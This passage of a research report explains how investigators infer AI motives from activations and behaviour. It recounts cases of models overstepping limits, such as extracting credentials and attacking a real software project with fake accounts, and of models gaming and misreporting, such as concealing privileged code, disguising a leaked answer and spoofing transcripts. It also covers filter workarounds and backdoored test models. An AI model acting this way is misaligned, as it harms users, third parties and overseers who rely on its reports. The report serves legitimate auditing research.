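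Anthropic does not report steering the features or changing the prompts in this case, so the link between the features and the omission is a correlation. Researchers could suppress the prompt-injection feature and see whether Claude then reported the stories. They could also replace the stories with equally suspicious ones that flattered Anthropic. If Claude ignored those as well, a wish to protect the company would be an unlikely cause.

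The same system card gives a reason to be cautious about feature names. A "fraud/deception" feature often became active when Claude played a human character, even in a harmless role-play. The activation may have reflected a check for whether the role-play was deceptive, or a judgment that it was. Anthropic could not rule out either explanation.

### Aggressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview investigates cases in which early versions of the model pursued a user's goal by means the user had not approved. In one session, the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed to do it before. The model then searched the computer for access tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

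The transcript shows that the model overstepped. Its activations also show that it represented the risk, because features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it searched. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

Anthropic speculates that zeal for the user's goal outweighed the risk, but later summaries may make this explanation seem stronger than it is. It rests partly on features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and discovering a reward, which became active as the model worked. Those features could reflect what the model was doing at each step rather than a desire that drove it.

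Steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature in either direction reduced the search for credentials. With the feature suppressed, the model never considered the risky method and tried ordinary ones. With it strengthened, the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A researcher who had only suppressed the feature might have concluded that it simply promoted the behaviour.

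In a larger experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step. It then had the model continue from there many times, adding different directions to its activations.

| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
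| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Activations recorded without steering showed a matching pattern, with positive emotion directions stronger than usual just before a destructive action and negative ones weaker. Together with the steering results, this is the best causal evidence in the investigation, and it points to a failure to stop and think. This diagnosis differs somewhat from zeal outweighing risk, since a model that doesn't deliberate may hardly weigh the risk at all. Both causes could also be at work, in different sessions.

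Anthropic had less success tracing how training had produced the behaviour. It compared the finished model with the version before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased the most, but the researchers could not attribute the change to particular internal representations. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better in some cases, because it found examples where training had rewarded very similar actions.

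### When the internals support "deception"

In rare sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview also covered up what they had done. One version lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file. The code then removed itself. In a comment in the code, the model gave a plausible reason for the removal, which was to keep later file comparisons clean.

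Here the activations helped to distinguish between two readings of the transcript. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote and ran the relevant code. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, which described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, so its agreement with the features matters more than its exact wording.

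In another session, the model had instructions not to read the database records containing the answer to its task. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the broad search was a mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating became active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the stated margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

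An annotator could have labelled the cover-up correctly from that sentence alone, so the activations only confirmed it. They were more useful for the search, where the same words could have come from an accident or a deliberate attempt to find the answer.

The verbaliser and the features can also seem to disagree. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model accepted that the filter was right, then wrote a script that let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by taking the features as a sign that the model was getting round a check, not that it thought doing so was wrong. That reading is reasonable, but it shows how much researchers still have to interpret the results themselves.

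### Two inquiries that relied on behaviour

Outside investigators usually have less access than the developer. Two inquiries in 2026 had to infer motives mainly from what models wrote and did.

The first came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers.

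Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, so they could not run the usual test of changing the prompt and running the agent again.

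The inference about motive is based partly on what the agents already had. Each needed to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, and within hours they had worked out how to generate these flags. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. Many were confident that their task was impossible to solve as intended. So they would have had little use for stolen solutions, but information about the scorer would have been valuable to them. Their reasoning and the jobs they assigned one another fit this account.

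This is stronger evidence than a motive stated in one transcript, because the stated aim also explains what the agents did and didn't pursue. But the transcripts aren't independent evidence, since the agents read one another's messages and could have picked up the same reasons from them. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, but this was outside the inquiry's scope.

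The transcripts were not fully reliable, because some agents had found a way to make them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring because the investigation depended on it.

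METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. One agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. An AI judge with that tendency could make an agent's motives look more innocent than they were.

The second inquiry came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real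 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

AISI could rerun the model, which METR could not do with the main model in its inquiry. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and examined the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this.

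If that belief caused the attacks, the attacks were a mistake rather than knowing misconduct, and correcting the belief should have made them rarer. AISI (2026) told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

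These results are evidence against the belief being the main cause, but they don't show what the model believed during the attack. It may not have believed the statement that the target was real, and in the rebuilt version the target was simulated. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from what it represented during the task. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, defended its own cheating but condemned the same behaviour in another agent. A probe like the one suggested for the shutdown experiment could test whether the model represented its target as real just before an attack.

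Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more likely to realise they were in a test. Anthropic looked for the origins of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause in training, but it thinks updated training environments have reduced such reasoning in later models.

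Internal evidence could help explain why the newer models attack less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic found evidence that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test could moderately increase misaligned behaviour. If the same intervention made the newer models attack as often as Mythos 5, awareness of the test would be the more likely explanation.

### Models with planted behaviours

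Nobody knows the true cause of these incidents, so we can't use them to measure how often a method of investigation gets the right answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created cases with a known answer by training hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

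Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two planting methods and two methods of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

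An AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best conversational tool raised this to 58.0 percent. With this tool, another model wrote varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

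Tools that read or altered a model's internals did worse. The table shows how adding one of these tools changed the success rate, averaged over the five the researchers tested.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

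The groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Internal tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to investigate. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool of any kind helped much with that group, and the best result was 2.1 points above ordinary chat.

Internal tools could still make a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The investigator found it in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with a conversational tool that made the model continue from a given opening.

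The problem arose partly because the investigator often failed to use the evidence it received. For example, some models cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a stronger investigator might narrow it.

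Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they were not inclined to commit, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. A confession obtained by steering is therefore poor evidence by itself.

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can discover an unknown behaviour. Explaining a known failure may only require choosing between a few possible causes, so internal tools could work better for that than they did on AuditBench. But these results don't support the assumption that access to internals automatically gives a better diagnosis than careful questioning.

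### Traces left by narrow training

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with narrow extra training, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave each model and its original version the same random web text and compared their activations:

δ = h(after training) − h(before training)

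Here h is the list of activations at one position in the text. They averaged δ over 10,000 texts unrelated to the training, separately for each of the first five positions. The averages still revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained to express a love of cats, converting δ into words produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding δ to the activations made the model mention cats in its answers to unrelated requests.

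An AI investigator with these results identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, using at most five prompts per model. An investigator that could only chat identified it for 39 percent, with up to 50 prompts. These findings contrast sharply with AuditBench's, but the comparison here used the original model as a reference, and the chat-only investigator lacked AuditBench's best conversational tools.

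The traces seem to arise because the training is narrow. Every example is about the same subject, so the model can do better on them by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the training's general aim. Broad training of the kind that produces chatbots left few or no traces.

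This seriously limits how well planted behaviours can validate internal tools. A habit that a frontier model acquires from varied training may not leave a comparable trace, so a tool that detects a planted habit could miss it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes the test more realistic, but in one small Llama model it also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant.

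### Two models that act identically

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a more direct test of motives. Researchers would create two models that take the same harmful action, one on purpose and the other by mistake. An investigator would write a report on each, and an independent judge, such as another AI model, would decide whether the report showed deliberate misconduct. A good investigation method should incriminate only the first model.

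The test needs the second model. Suppose the probability that a model acted deliberately is 0.5 before the investigation. If a method labels deliberate models as deliberate 80 percent of the time and mistaken ones as deliberate 20 percent of the time, that label raises the probability to 0.8. If it labels both kinds as deliberate 80 percent of the time, the probability stays at 0.5, however convincing the report sounds. A sceptical observer who started at 0.05 would reach only about 0.17 even with the better method, and would want further evidence.

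*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough version that its researchers tried. An agent has to repay a friend whose email address contains the name "thompson". One model has secret instructions to send the money to an almost identical address, spelled "thompsom". A second model repays the friend, and the researchers then change the spelling throughout its record, so both records show a payment to the wrong address.

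The researchers call this version "hacky", and internal evidence could distinguish the two models too easily. The first model's prompt tells it to deceive, and a probe might detect that instruction without identifying any motive of the model's own. The second model made no mistake, because the researchers added the error to its record afterwards. If they ran the edited record through the model again, its activations would be those of a model paying the only address it could see.

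A harder version would use one model that misreads the address on its own and another that has learned, through varied training, to divert payments without being instructed to. These two models would provide the kind of reference cases that the archive folder example lacked.
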